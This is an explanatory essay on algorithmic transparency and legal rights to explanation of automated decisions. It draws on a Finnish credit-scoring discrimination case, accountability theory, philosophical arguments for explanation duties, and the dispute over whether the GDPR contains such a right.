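# Transparency and explanation rights for automated decisions, and what they do for democratic accountability

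## What is an automated decision, and who answers to whom for it?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or effectively determines, by applying fixed rules or a statistical model. Public authorities use such software to award benefits, allocate housing, process immigration cases and identify suspected fraud. Companies use it to score borrowers and screen job applicants. The people affected often cannot see how the software reached its result, and legislators in Europe and elsewhere have responded with duties of algorithmic transparency. Algorithmic transparency means disclosing that a decision system exists, what it is for, which data and rules it uses, how well it performs and sometimes its source code. Some laws go further and grant a right to explanation, a person's legal claim to learn how an automated decision about them was made.

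Supporters of transparency and explanation duties expect them to make the organisations behind the software accountable. Whether they do depends on what accountability involves and who can demand it. An ordinary refusal of credit in Finland illustrates most of the elements involved.

### A refused loan

In July 2015 the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, from a sparsely populated rural area, who was trying to buy building materials online. *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, published by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, reports that the company used its own customer records, a register of payment defaults and a score from an outside provider. Neither set of records counted against the man, so the refusal rested on the score. Because he had no defaults, the scoring system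 gave him points for his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue. It based the points on the share of people in each group with poor credit records, so men got fewer than women and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. Nobody asked what he earned, and he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish.

He asked for the reasons. The company first replied that it did not need to justify its decision. It then said that it had based the decision on a credit rating from a scoring service, that such services do not consider the individual applicant's creditworthiness, and that this might seem unfair.

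Many people contributed to that refusal. Parliament had required lenders to check whether borrowers could repay, and had outlawed discrimination by age, language and gender. According to FIN-FSA (2020), a notice to banks from Finland's Financial Supervisory Authority, the preparatory papers for the Consumer Protection Act allow statistical methods in the repayment check, generally as a complement to other information. Whoever built the scoring model chose the variables, and the provider sold the result. Svea Ekonomi bought it, set the criteria that applicants had to meet, and left income out of the application. Finally, someone drafted the company's replies. Decisions at a benefits agency involve a similar set of people. A ministry drafts the eligibility rules, the agency commissions a system, a vendor's developers turn the rules or old case files into a program, and a caseworker may sign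 the resulting decision.

### Rules, models and signatures

Svea Ekonomi also used a much simpler method, a categorical upper age limit for credit. *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a notice on the European Data Protection Board's website, concerns a separate complaint about this limit. The limit is a fixed rule that somebody wrote and that can be stated in one sentence, so a regulator can say what is wrong with it. The Finnish regulator objected that age alone does not describe a person's solvency or willingness to pay.

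A statistical model instead compares the applicant with people who resemble them on certain variables, and estimates from those people's payment records how the applicant will behave. Probably nobody at the company decided that young Finnish-speaking men in the countryside should pay up front. That result followed from the figures once somebody had decided which variables to count. Asking who chose the treatment is therefore of little use with a model, because people made the choices earlier, when they selected the data, the variables, the outcome to predict and the pass mark.

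Software's role in a decision also varies. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, count a process as automated if it produces a decision directly or gives a human decision-maker information to rely on "in whole or in part". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data since May 2018, applies its strictest rules only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a person's final approval can affect whether those rules apply.

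A signature alone doesn't show who made the decision. A caseworker who weighs a fraud score against the rest of the file, and sometimes departs from it, is deciding with the help of software. If the caseworker routinely approves whatever the score indicates, the software has in effect made the decision. To tell which is happening, an outsider needs to know how long staff spend on a file and how often they overrule the score. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) takes up Cobbe's point that, under English law, the official in charge may need a way to show that they did not simply adopt the machine's output.

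### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell identified three reasons why outsiders cannot see how an algorithm works, and Cobbe and colleagues extended them to the whole process around the model.

One obstacle to explanation is deliberate secrecy. In Australia, an applicant asked how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies. The information existed and someone could have disclosed it, but the applicant received none because the system belonged to a third party that held intellectual property in it.

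Another obstacle is a lack of technical literacy. If Svea Ekonomi's supplier had published its program code in 2015, a programmer could have followed it, but most applicants could not have. Publishing code helps only people who can hire an expert or persuade one to help.

The last is the complexity of the model. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, contrasts a decision tree for loans, in which anyone can trace how income and credit history led to the answer, with large language models, which are too complex to trace in this way. If an employer uses such a model to rank job applications, even a willing employer with an expert's help can't produce a readable line of reasoning for the ranking. They can at best provide a post-hoc explanation, which is computed afterwards and approximates what the model did.

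Secrecy and complexity therefore need different remedies, because a court order can end secrecy but does nothing about complexity. The Finnish score was simple enough that a table of points would have explained it. People who blame "the black box" for a refusal like that one are usually excusing someone who was responsible for it.

Cobbe and colleagues add unwitting opacity to Burrell's sources of opacity, and it may be more common than any of hers. It arises when the people who commission and run a system do not think to record why they wanted it, what they tested or who approved it, so they have nothing to disclose when asked. Cobbe and colleagues also warn, following Stohl and others, that too much information can obscure what matters just as too little can, whether an organisation hides the relevant page on purpose or never considers who will read it.

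### What accountability consists of

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor "may face consequences". A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, or a single person such as a minister or a journalist. Much of the research on algorithms has since adopted this definition, which is narrower than the common use of "accountability" to mean openness or good government in general.

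The relationship has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did and, when something has gone wrong, explains and defends its conduct. The forum then questions the actor about whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgment, and the actor may face consequences, from a fine to a ruined reputation.

Scholars have disputed whether the last stage belongs in the definition, since some consider reporting and debate enough. Bovens includes it, arguing that the possibility of sanctions distinguishes being held to account from providing information without any commitment. Sanctions only have to be possible, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, can only investigate and recommend, and rely on another body to act.

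The Finnish case went slowly through all three stages. The first was Svea Ekonomi's replies to the applicant, which the company handled badly. He then petitioned the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, a public official who investigated for more than a year and tried to reconcile the parties. When that failed, the ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. On 21 March 2018 the tribunal prohibited the practice and imposed a conditional fine of €100,000, payable if the company did not comply. The company had six months to comply, according to the Finnish news service MTV Uutiset. It said it would appeal but never did.

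If the company had published its whole scoring table in 2015, the applicant could have quickly seen that his gender and language had led to the refusal. He could not have learned from the table why they counted, and the refusal would have stood until a body with the power to change it took up the case. Bovens makes the same distinction. He calls openness a very important prerequisite for accountability because it may give forums the information they need, but says it does not necessarily bring scrutiny by any particular forum. The case also hints at a difficulty for advocates of disclosure, since the details seem to have come out mainly because an official with a mandate obtained them.

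Identifying the actor is harder than the definition suggests. So many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Software adds contributors from outside the organisation. In recruitment, *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes vendors that claim neutrality while employers rely on the vendors' assurances of compliance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that knowledge of a risk often stays with one supplier, probably for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise only when components from several suppliers are combined.

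One approach is to hold the organisation as a whole responsible and leave it to deal with its own suppliers. Finland's financial supervisor does this with banks, which must answer for the legality of their lending whether they score customers themselves or buy the scores. This is simple, and customers know whom to complain about, but the organisation may not know how the decision was made. The researcher Maranke Wieringa, whose reading of Bovens is summarised in *Computer Says No* (2021), prefers a networked account, in which several actors each explain and justify their own part over the life of the system.

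### Explaining a decision and justifying it

A system-level explanation describes how a decision system works in general. In this case, the system-level explanation is that the system awards points by residence, gender, age and language, in proportion to each group's record of default. A decision-level explanation describes how one decision came about. Here, the applicant had no defaults on file, so the group points decided the outcome, and he would have passed if he were a woman. A company can give either explanation without the other. It may publish a general description without telling applicants why they were refused, or tell an applicant which factor led to the refusal without disclosing publicly that the same factor leads to thousands of refusals.

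Neither amounts to a justification, which gives the reasons why a decision was lawful and right. Brandes distinguishes how a decision was made from what makes it acceptable, and finds the same distinction in EU law, where the Court of Justice treats a missing or inadequate statement of reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. The lender in Finland eventually tried to justify its decision on economic grounds, according to the ombudsman's statement published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. The tribunal accepted that checking creditworthiness is a legitimate aim but rejected the means. It held that gender could never count, that the use of native language was particularly objectionable, and that age might be relevant mainly for young applicants. An accurate explanation of the score would therefore have helped the case against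 the lender.

*Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021) describes a scenario in which a bank sends a rejected applicant its complete points table. The applicant scored 201, and the threshold is 210. The table also shows that men receive 39 points and women 37, a difference too small to change the outcome for anyone nine points short. The table fully explains the decision, but it cannot settle whether a bank may award points for being male.

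Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate two further things that people want from an explanation. Recourse is help with getting a better decision next time. Contestation means challenging a decision already taken and having somebody review it and, if it is wrong, correct it. An explanation can help with one but not the other. "You would have got the loan as a woman" is useless as advice, but it gives the applicant strong grounds for a complaint. Huang and Grote use "justification" only for the use of a model across everyone it affects. Lawyers use the word more broadly, since a court may want reasons for a single decision too. But the paper still usefully divides responsibility between the person contesting a decision, who has to find the error, and those who build and use the model, who have to show that it is reliable.

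### The forums and what they need

Bovens counts at least five kinds of accountability: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. Each has its own forums, which ask for different information and judge by different standards. The main ones for automated decisions are:

| Forum | What it can do | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The person affected | Correct the data, reapply, complain or sue | That software was involved, the data and main grounds in their own case, where to object and by when |
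| Courts and tribunals | Annul a decision, prohibit a practice, order a remedy | The grounds at the time of the decision, the factors that counted, who really decided, how comparable people fared |
| Regulators and ombudsmen | Investigate, order changes, fine or refer a case | Documentation of the whole system, records of many decisions, contracts with suppliers |
| Auditors | Examine and report | Test results, error rates, costs, whether the system does what its owner bought it to do |
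| Parliament | Question ministers, change the law or the budget | Which systems exist, their legal basis, the policy choices inside them, their effects on different groups |
| The press | Publicise, and so prompt other forums | That a system exists, documents and data to test it with, people willing to describe their cases |
| Voters | Remove a government | What the system does to people, in plain terms, and which politicians answer for it |

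Source code hardly appears in the table. According to Cobbe and colleagues, courts applying English administrative law generally review whether the process was proper rather than whether the outcome was right. They check whether the decision-maker considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and can often do this by examining the choice of factors, the training data and the inputs, without understanding the model's inner workings. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that information for any forum should be relevant to it, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. Information that satisfies an auditor may well be incomprehensible to an applicant.

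The person affected by a decision has the strongest interest in it and the least power. Bovens doubts that accountability to clients and citizens is always full accountability, since they often cannot judge or sanction anyone. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) accordingly treats the public as a third party, separate from the actor and the forum, that needs ways to get harm recognised and redressed. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) would include in the forum almost anyone harmed by blameworthy conduct and give them a right to demand explanations. In Finland, the applicant started the process but made none of the decisions.

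Voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate it to ministers, who delegate it to officials, and each group answers to the one that gave it power. This chain of accountability can include a benefits agency, but it does not include a private lender, whose managers answer to no minister. Democratic control over a lender's scoring therefore has to work through legislation and the bodies that enforce it.

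Those bodies have the advantage of seeing many firms at once. The ombudsman said after the ruling that other creditors appeared to use similar scoring, and the financial supervisor urged banks in 2020 to take the tribunal's view into account. FIN-FSA's *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers’ creditworthiness* (2026) relied on lenders' own answers, but it still found that eight years after the tribunal's decision, some credit institutions had never assessed their scoring criteria against equality law.

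## Why would a democracy owe people an explanation?

After refusing the man, Svea Ekonomi first told him that it did not need to justify its decision. A statute can require companies to explain such decisions, but there must be a reason for the statute. Explanations cost money, and a correct decision is still correct if nobody explains it. Philosophers and lawyers have nevertheless offered several arguments that people who use software to make decisions must explain them. The arguments differ on who owes the explanation, to whom, and how detailed it must be.

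### Justifying power to people who disagree

One argument comes from public reason, a strand of political philosophy that runs from Rousseau and Kant to John Rawls. Reasonable people disagree about religion, morality and even what counts as good evidence, yet they have to live under the same rules. For automated decisions, the argument goes like this:

1. Power over people who reasonably disagree is legitimate only if its holder can justify it on grounds that all of them could accept.
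2. An automated decision system exercises such power, and its builders inevitably put contestable assumptions into it, about what the data show and about what is fair.
3. So whoever uses the system must be able to defend those assumptions on shared grounds.

This fills a gap in Bovens's definition of accountability, which leaves open what a forum should accept as a good answer. A bank might point to its model's past success, the science behind a psychometric test, or even divine providence. If the bank's own standards decide whether that answer is good enough, giving an account becomes a formality, but if the applicant's standards decide, anyone who distrusts statistics can veto even the most careful system. Shared grounds bind both the decision-maker and the person affected, so a tenant who used to find flats easily because landlords favoured his religion has no valid complaint when a new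 scoring system stops favouring it.

The argument also gives people a way to object to decisions based on accurate statistics. Women may on average drive more safely than men, but being a woman does not make anyone drive safely, and a man can reasonably object to paying a higher premium based on that correlation. The same objection applies to the Finnish points for gender.

Nobody has settled what the shared grounds include. Companies still need to explain their decisions after parliament has passed a discrimination law, though a critic could also say that this makes them justify themselves a second time. Legislators can't foresee every system, and a company may not notice it is breaking a law until it has to write down what its system does. Finland's discrimination law didn't help the refused applicant until somebody made the lender defend its score.

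A variant of the argument applies specifically to public authorities. The philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that citizens have an interest both in being treated as equals by the state and in being able to see that they are. On this view, an official decision must serve ends that the legislature chose and rest on reasons that connect the law to the facts of the case. The person affected must also have access to those reasons. Statistical models make it hard to connect the law to the individual case. For example, police may fine a driver whose measured speed was over the limit, but not someone for owning a type of car that speeders like.

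The variant tolerates a good deal of opacity about individual decisions. Nobody asks police officers to explain how they matched a face to a driving licence, so little is lost if a camera does the matching. An agency might even use an opaque model legitimately if it publicly gave its reasons for adopting the model and people could appeal to a body that did not rely on one.

### Explaining oneself to the governed

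Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that justification alone is not enough. Rulers can show that a decision was right and still leave everyone in the dark about how they reached it and whether it was theirs to make. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and beliefs without their being able to do the same in return. To govern is to settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution works. The argument has five steps:

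1. People may use governing power over important matters only if they follow proper procedures and have the authority to use it (Lazar allows for exceptions where an extremely valuable goal requires them).
2. They meet these conditions only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that they do.
3. Nobody can determine this unless those in power can explain how decisions come about and who makes them.
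4. Governments and some companies now govern by means of software.
5. They must therefore be able to explain their decision systems to the community they govern.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which Lazar calls the publicity requirement. Lazar defends it with a story about a town that appoints 100 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders you to pick up litter that you did not drop. The constable can't prove the appointment, and neither you nor a bystander seems to have any reason to obey. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give the constables authority and failed, because it appointed them in secret.

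The story is not decisive. Perhaps the constables do have authority and only lack proof of it, just as the winner of an honest election would still have won if a fire destroyed the ballots before a recount. If so, a government could be legitimate without anybody being able to know it, and step 2 would be false as a general claim about legitimacy. But Lazar can still make a narrower claim, which is enough for an argument about accountability. Proper procedure, as Lazar understands it, includes people's ability to challenge and eventually replace those in power, and people can't do this over breaches they have no way of detecting.

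Most writers on the subject think a decision-maker owes an explanation to the person affected. Lazar thinks it owes one primarily to the political community, in whose name it acts. Someone who gets the right result through an improper process may have no complaint, but everyone else does, because they have a say in who exercises power and how. Spain's Supreme Court has appealed to a related idea, which it calls "digital democracy".

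On this view, the decision-maker must be able to explain any decision if asked, but need not explain every one, and an explanation of the system as a whole is often enough. Citizens need to know which rules the system applies, what data its builders trained it on, whether it treats like cases alike, and whether a trivial change in the inputs would have reversed the result. They also need a record of who authorised whom. Lazar does not ask for a technical account of the model's internal workings.

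### Speaking up for oneself

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a proprietary model for rating teachers, and used its results in deciding whom to fire. Dismissed teachers could not find anyone to tell them why they had lost their jobs. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) compares them with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested, tried and executed without ever learning the charge.

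Her argument concerns the individual, where Lazar's concerns the community. It rests on what she calls informed self-advocacy, a cluster of three abilities: to have a say in the rules, to plan one's conduct around them, and to get mistakes and unfairness put right. She follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on other people's discretion:

1. People have a right to a protection if it guards a weighty, widespread interest against a standing threat, does so better than the alternatives, and comes at a tolerable cost.
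2. In hierarchical institutions that people can't avoid, they have such an interest in informed self-advocacy, and opaque decisions threaten it.
3. Explanations protect this interest better than other kinds of information do.
4. Explanations come at a tolerable cost.
5. People therefore have a right to explanations.

Different abilities call for different explanations. Someone planning ahead needs to know the rules and what kinds of conduct tend to satisfy them. Someone contesting a decision, or commenting on a proposed rule, needs to know the rule and the main reasons in its favour. In both cases, Vredenburgh means a fairly general account, not a detailed reconstruction of one decision.

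Kyle Behm's experience seems to count against step 3. In 2012 and 2013 Behm applied for several service jobs he was qualified for, took personality tests for them and was rejected every time. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father filed a discrimination complaint with the federal employment regulator. So a piece of evidence, without any explanation, was enough to start holding the employers to account. Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer. Most people would not have known what the score stood for, or that they had grounds to object.

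Step 4 poses a dilemma. An explanation simple enough for most people may be too rough to help them, and an accurate one that fits each person's circumstances may burden the decision-maker too much. Vredenburgh proposes requiring a high-level description of the rules and giving people free experts to help them use it. Caseworkers used to provide this kind of help. When Indiana automated welfare eligibility, a state senator complained that people who received a notice of "failure to cooperate" no longer had anyone to call to find out which document or signature was missing.

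A high-level description of how an automated system works can be enough for people to correct its mistakes. Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, known as Robodebt, spread people's annual income evenly over the year, so it sent false debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised this method, recipients could correct mistakes without a detailed account of their own case.

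But Robodebt applied a fixed rule, and complex models are harder to explain. Vredenburgh relies on techniques that approximate a complex model with a simpler one, and she acknowledges that the result may be inaccurate and may even give people a false sense of understanding. In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) doubts that anyone can get explanations from automated systems that would serve the purposes people have in mind. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted.

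Vredenburgh argues that when the stakes are high, an institution that distributes harms or entitlements must not use a procedure so opaque that people can't learn how to comply with its rules. For a benefits agency, the right to explanation can therefore limit which models it may use.

### Due process and the programmer's rules

American lawyers reach a similar conclusion from the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires the government to give people notice and a chance to be heard before it acts against their important interests. The guarantee covers decisions about individuals. In 1908 the Supreme Court required a hearing for Denver property owners whom the city had taxed based on facts specific to each of them. In 1915 it held that no hearing was required for a tax increase that applied to everybody, because people can't all have a direct voice in making a general rule.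 For many general rules, agencies instead have to publish a proposal and invite comments.

Citron argues in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation undermines the procedural safeguards for both individual decisions and general rules. Congress and the courts let agencies grow powerful on condition that they followed these procedures, which work only if an agency states its reasons. An automated system makes decisions about individuals. Its programmers also make general rules, usually without meaning to, by changing the substance of a policy as they translate it into code. If the agency doesn't give reasons for the decisions or the rules, it keeps its power without meeting the condition.

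Much of her evidence comes from public benefits programs. The systems in Colorado and Texas did not record the facts and rules behind each step of a decision, so nobody could review the decisions properly. Texas also expected to cut 60 per cent of its eligibility workers within two years. People who did get a hearing often faced an officer who assumed the computer was right.

An expert witness could challenge that assumption, but Citron expects courts to refuse to require one, because they decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing its cost against its benefit. The cost of deciphering a system falls on a single case, while the benefit is shared by everyone the system would otherwise misjudge. Weighing costs and benefits case by case will therefore tend to undervalue explanation, even when the affected group as a whole would gain from it.

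Most of these agencies could have explained their systems, since people had written the rules, but they lacked a record. This is the unwitting opacity that Cobbe and colleagues describe. Citron's argument is less ambitious than the philosophers' and harder to reject, because she asks the state only to keep promises it has already made.

Citron does not expect better notices alone to solve the problem. She proposes partly replacing the contest between citizen and agency, which automation has made ineffective, with quality control by officials. In a later article, *The Automated Administrative State*, Citron and Ryan Calo argue that agencies should adopt automated tools only when the tools enhance the agencies' legitimacy.

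### Systems that leave no room for people

The agencies Citron describes could have explained their decisions but didn't, whereas Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* is about systems that even their operators can't follow. He defines an algocracy as a system of governance in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do within it. He separates the worry that such systems use people's data covertly, which is about privacy, from the worry that they are beyond human understanding, which is about legitimacy.

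The argument is modelled on one by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by experts. If good outcomes make decisions legitimate, and a few people know best how to reach them, it seems to follow that those few should rule. Estlund resists this conclusion partly because the experts may be unable to justify their decisions in terms that everyone else can understand. Danaher puts algorithms in the experts' place:

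1. Legitimate public decision procedures must let people take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. That reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the process with an Amazon warehouse in which software places each item wherever there is space. The arrangement is efficient, and the workers know its purpose, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. He fears that public authorities will gradually become similarly dependent as they adopt useful systems.

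Danaher argues that people must be able to examine the factors a system uses, though not in extremely fine detail, as well as know what the system is for. If a tax office uses software to select people for audit, telling taxpayers that the software finds likely evaders isn't enough. The required level of detail remains vague, and a sceptic may ask whether taxpayers ever knew how human inspectors chose whom to audit.

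Danaher thinks it would be wrong to dismantle algorithmic systems, because they can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed office would miss and might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. He weighs the loss of comprehension against these benefits and looks for ways to keep people involved. Advocates of disclosure face a further difficulty, because publishing an explanation may help people understand a decision but gives them no part in making it.

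### Which arguments reach a private company

Not all of these arguments apply to a lender or a credit bureau, a company that compiles records on borrowers and often scores them. Constitutional due process binds the government. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) proposes new law that would extend due process safeguards to private scoring, so that regulators could test the systems and individuals could challenge decisions based on faulty scores. Danaher's argument concerns public decisions. So does the version of public reason based on Christiano, because a bank has no duty to pursue the legislature's aims. Philosophers disagree about whether public reason in general applies only to the state or to anyone with power over others. Even the broader versions exempt some private choices, such as whom to date.

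Vredenburgh's argument is the broadest, covering private institutions that people can't realistically avoid because they distribute goods that everyone needs a fair chance of getting, such as credit. How much explanation a lender owes applicants depends on the market. If the law made banks use several different scoring models, a rejection under one would matter less, and applicants would have a weaker claim to a personal explanation. She is more cautious about employers, since a single job application usually has lower stakes than a credit decision, and she does not settle which labour market decisions require an explanation.

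Lazar's argument applies to a company only if the company governs. Lazar thinks the large online platforms do. For example, they enforce copyright on behalf of states, and remove too much content in order to limit their own liability. Users may have accepted the terms of service, but consent means little without a reasonable alternative, and the data one person shares can affect others who never agreed.

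Whether credit decisions count as governing is less clear. Lazar observes that widely used software concentrates power. The head of the company behind COMPAS, a risk score used in American pre-trial decisions, could affect defendants in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. By the same reasoning, a credit bureau whose scores most lenders buy comes closer to governing than a single finance company. In the Finnish case, the company that supplied the score might have owed the public more of an explanation than Svea Ekonomi, the only company the applicant dealt with.

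### Objections

John Zerilli and colleagues have asked whether critics hold algorithms to a double standard, since people often can't explain their own decisions and may invent a reason afterwards. Lazar replies that legitimacy doesn't depend on access to anyone's private thoughts. Whether or not software was involved, an institution can say what procedure it followed, what evidence it used and whether the person who decided had the authority to do so. Vredenburgh's argument also applies to human bureaucracies, as her use of Kafka suggests. The double-standard objection is therefore sound against anyone who demands more of software than of officials, but it gives no reason to demand less of either.

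The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that American administrative law never required complete transparency, and that an agency can meet its duty to give reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. They may well be right about the law. Their standard is also close to what Lazar and Vredenburgh ask for at the level of the system, since neither Lazar nor Vredenburgh wants an account of the model's internal workings. It would not satisfy Danaher, who thinks that people need more than the general rationale, or anyone who wants reasons specific to each case. But the benefits systems that Citron describes would have failed even this modest standard, because an agency can't explain rules that its programmers have changed without its knowledge.

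The philosopher Alex John London argues that in medicine, accuracy matters more than intelligibility. Most patients would choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that medicine has advantages government often lacks, since researchers can test treatments in randomised trials and doctors generally want what their patients want. When a judge detains a defendant because a model predicts rearrest, for example, nobody can check the prediction, because the defendant was not released.

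The objection is stronger where outcomes can be checked, and there Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead of their explanations. It is also stronger in tasks where nobody can state the criteria in advance because working out what matters is part of the task. In those tasks, a person or model that decides by a simple, checkable standard may be less accurate. But judging an agency by its outcomes still requires transparency about performance, because the agency must publish its error rates and show how different groups fare.

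If a decision-maker discloses how its system works, people can game it by changing their behaviour to get the result they want. Lazar accepts that this is sometimes a good reason to keep such information from the people affected. The decision-maker can still explain itself to elected representatives in private, as armed forces do. That protects the public's interest in oversight but does not help an individual who wants to challenge a decision.

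Vredenburgh's answer is to tell people what causes the outcome an institution cares about, rather than which proxies it measures. A university that knows only a ranking's criteria may build a recreation centre to climb it. Knowing what improves student welfare would give the university a reason to do that instead. Gaming is also a weak excuse for secrecy when a system relies on things people can hardly change. The Finnish applicant could not have gamed the points for age or mother tongue.

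### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

Advocates often call transparency a precondition for accountability, which can mean different things. They may mean that transparency is necessary, so that no one can hold a decision-maker to account without it. A single case of accountability without transparency would refute that claim. They may mean that it is sufficient, so that accountability follows whenever a system is transparent. A single transparent system that nobody ever had to answer for would refute that. Or they may mean only that transparency makes accountability more likely. Individual cases can't refute this last claim, so testing it requires comparing many systems.

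Who gets to see what also matters. The Finnish case shows that accountability does not always require prior disclosure to the public, but it is still consistent with the claim that some forum has to know what happened.

Lazar treats transparency as necessary, in that the community or its representatives must be able to get an explanation. His argument does not depend on transparency being sufficient, since an explanation may reveal that a government had no authority to act. For Citron, a meaningful hearing requires reasons, but her account of officers who defer to computers shows why reasons alone are not enough. Danaher holds that legitimacy requires comprehension and, separately, participation. Public reason requires a justification, and an institution might sometimes be able to justify using a model without being able to explain each result.

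Vredenburgh makes the weaker claim that explanations are *typically* necessary, meaning that they usually protect people better than the alternatives. She regards them as one part of a package of rights. Someone whose benefits the state has stopped needs an explanation to tell whether they have grounds to appeal, and an appeals process to get the decision reversed.

None of these authors has to assume that transparency is enough on its own. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that explanations sometimes serve a purpose but doubt that there should be a general right to them. They need to assume only that transparency can help. On their view, whether a particular duty to explain is worth the burden it imposes depends largely on how much it achieves in practice.

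## Does European data protection law give a right to an explanation?

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the GDPR gives a right to an explanation. The regulation's binding articles do not mention such a right, and computer scientists and lawyers had argued about whether it contains one since soon after the EU adopted it in April 2016. The Court found the right in the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", which both sides had been quoting for years.

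### The wording

Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's data, to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, Article 14 applies when it obtains the data from another source, and Article 15 applies when the person requests access. Article 22 adds safeguards against automated decisions. Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, repeats those safeguards and adds a right to an explanation of the decision.

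| Provision | When it applies | What the person should get |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | When the controller collects data from the person | Notice of any automated decision-making, meaningful information about its logic, and its significance and "envisaged consequences" |
| Article 14(2)(g) | When the controller obtains the data elsewhere | The same |
| Article 15(1)(h) | When the person asks | The same |
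| Article 22(3) | When the controller makes an automated decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented | At least human intervention, a chance to state their view and a chance to contest the decision |
| Recital 71 | Not binding | The safeguards in Article 22(3), plus "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" |

Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Controllers may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises them. The safeguards in Article 22(3) don't cover decisions authorised by law, which probably include many made by a benefits agency. For those decisions, the authorising law must itself provide suitable safeguards.

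The recitals of an EU law set out the legislators' reasons for it. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) cites a 1989 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a recital may help to interpret a rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". A judge can therefore use Recital 71 to resolve a doubt about what an article means, but a person can't sue for an explanation on the basis of the recital alone.

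### The case for a right and the case against

Goodman and Flaxman told machine-learning researchers in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right for people to ask for an explanation of decisions about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. People could then find out which features mattered most, or whether belonging to a minority made an applicant less likely to get a loan.

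Goodman and Flaxman's short legal argument at first relied on Recital 71, as Selbst and Powles (2017) point out in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*. When they quoted the recital's words "after such assessment", they inserted "algorithmic" before "assessment". But the phrase comes from a European Parliament draft, where it referred to an assessment by a human, so the recital may originally have meant reasons given by a human reviewer. In a later version of the paper, Goodman and Flaxman acknowledged that recitals are not law and relied instead on the "meaningful information" in Articles 13 and 14, together with the safeguards in Article 22.

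Wachter and colleagues replied that the GDPR granted no right to an explanation of a particular decision. They accepted that people could demand a system-level explanation, and called this a "right to be informed". They went through the provisions in turn:

- **Article 22(3)** lists safeguards and omits explanation. The Parliament's 2013 draft had included an explanation in the binding article, the Council's 2014 draft moved it to a recital, and the final text followed the Council. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the legislators had left it out on purpose.
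- **Articles 13 and 14** apply around the time a controller obtains the data, before it has decided anything. Nobody can explain a decision that has not happened yet.
- **Article 15** uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14, including "envisaged consequences", which look to the future. If the legislators had wanted it to cover past decisions, they could have used the wording of Recital 71.

The argument against a right to an explanation was weakest on Article 15, because people can make a request under it at any time, including after a decision. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that the wording alone did not settle the question, so they looked at how countries had applied the GDPR's predecessor, the 1995 Data Protection Directive. The directive gave people a right to know the "logic involved" in automated decisions. In France and Britain, companies had to name the factors they considered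 but not the exact weight of each. Germany had enacted a separate right to have an unfavourable automated decision explained, which would have been unnecessary if "logic involved" already covered it. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed the credit bureau SCHUFA to keep its formula, weights and comparison groups secret.

They also objected that it would be unfair to fine companies for breaching a duty that no article clearly stated. But they acknowledged that courts might one day read a right to explanation into the "suitable measures" that Article 22 requires.

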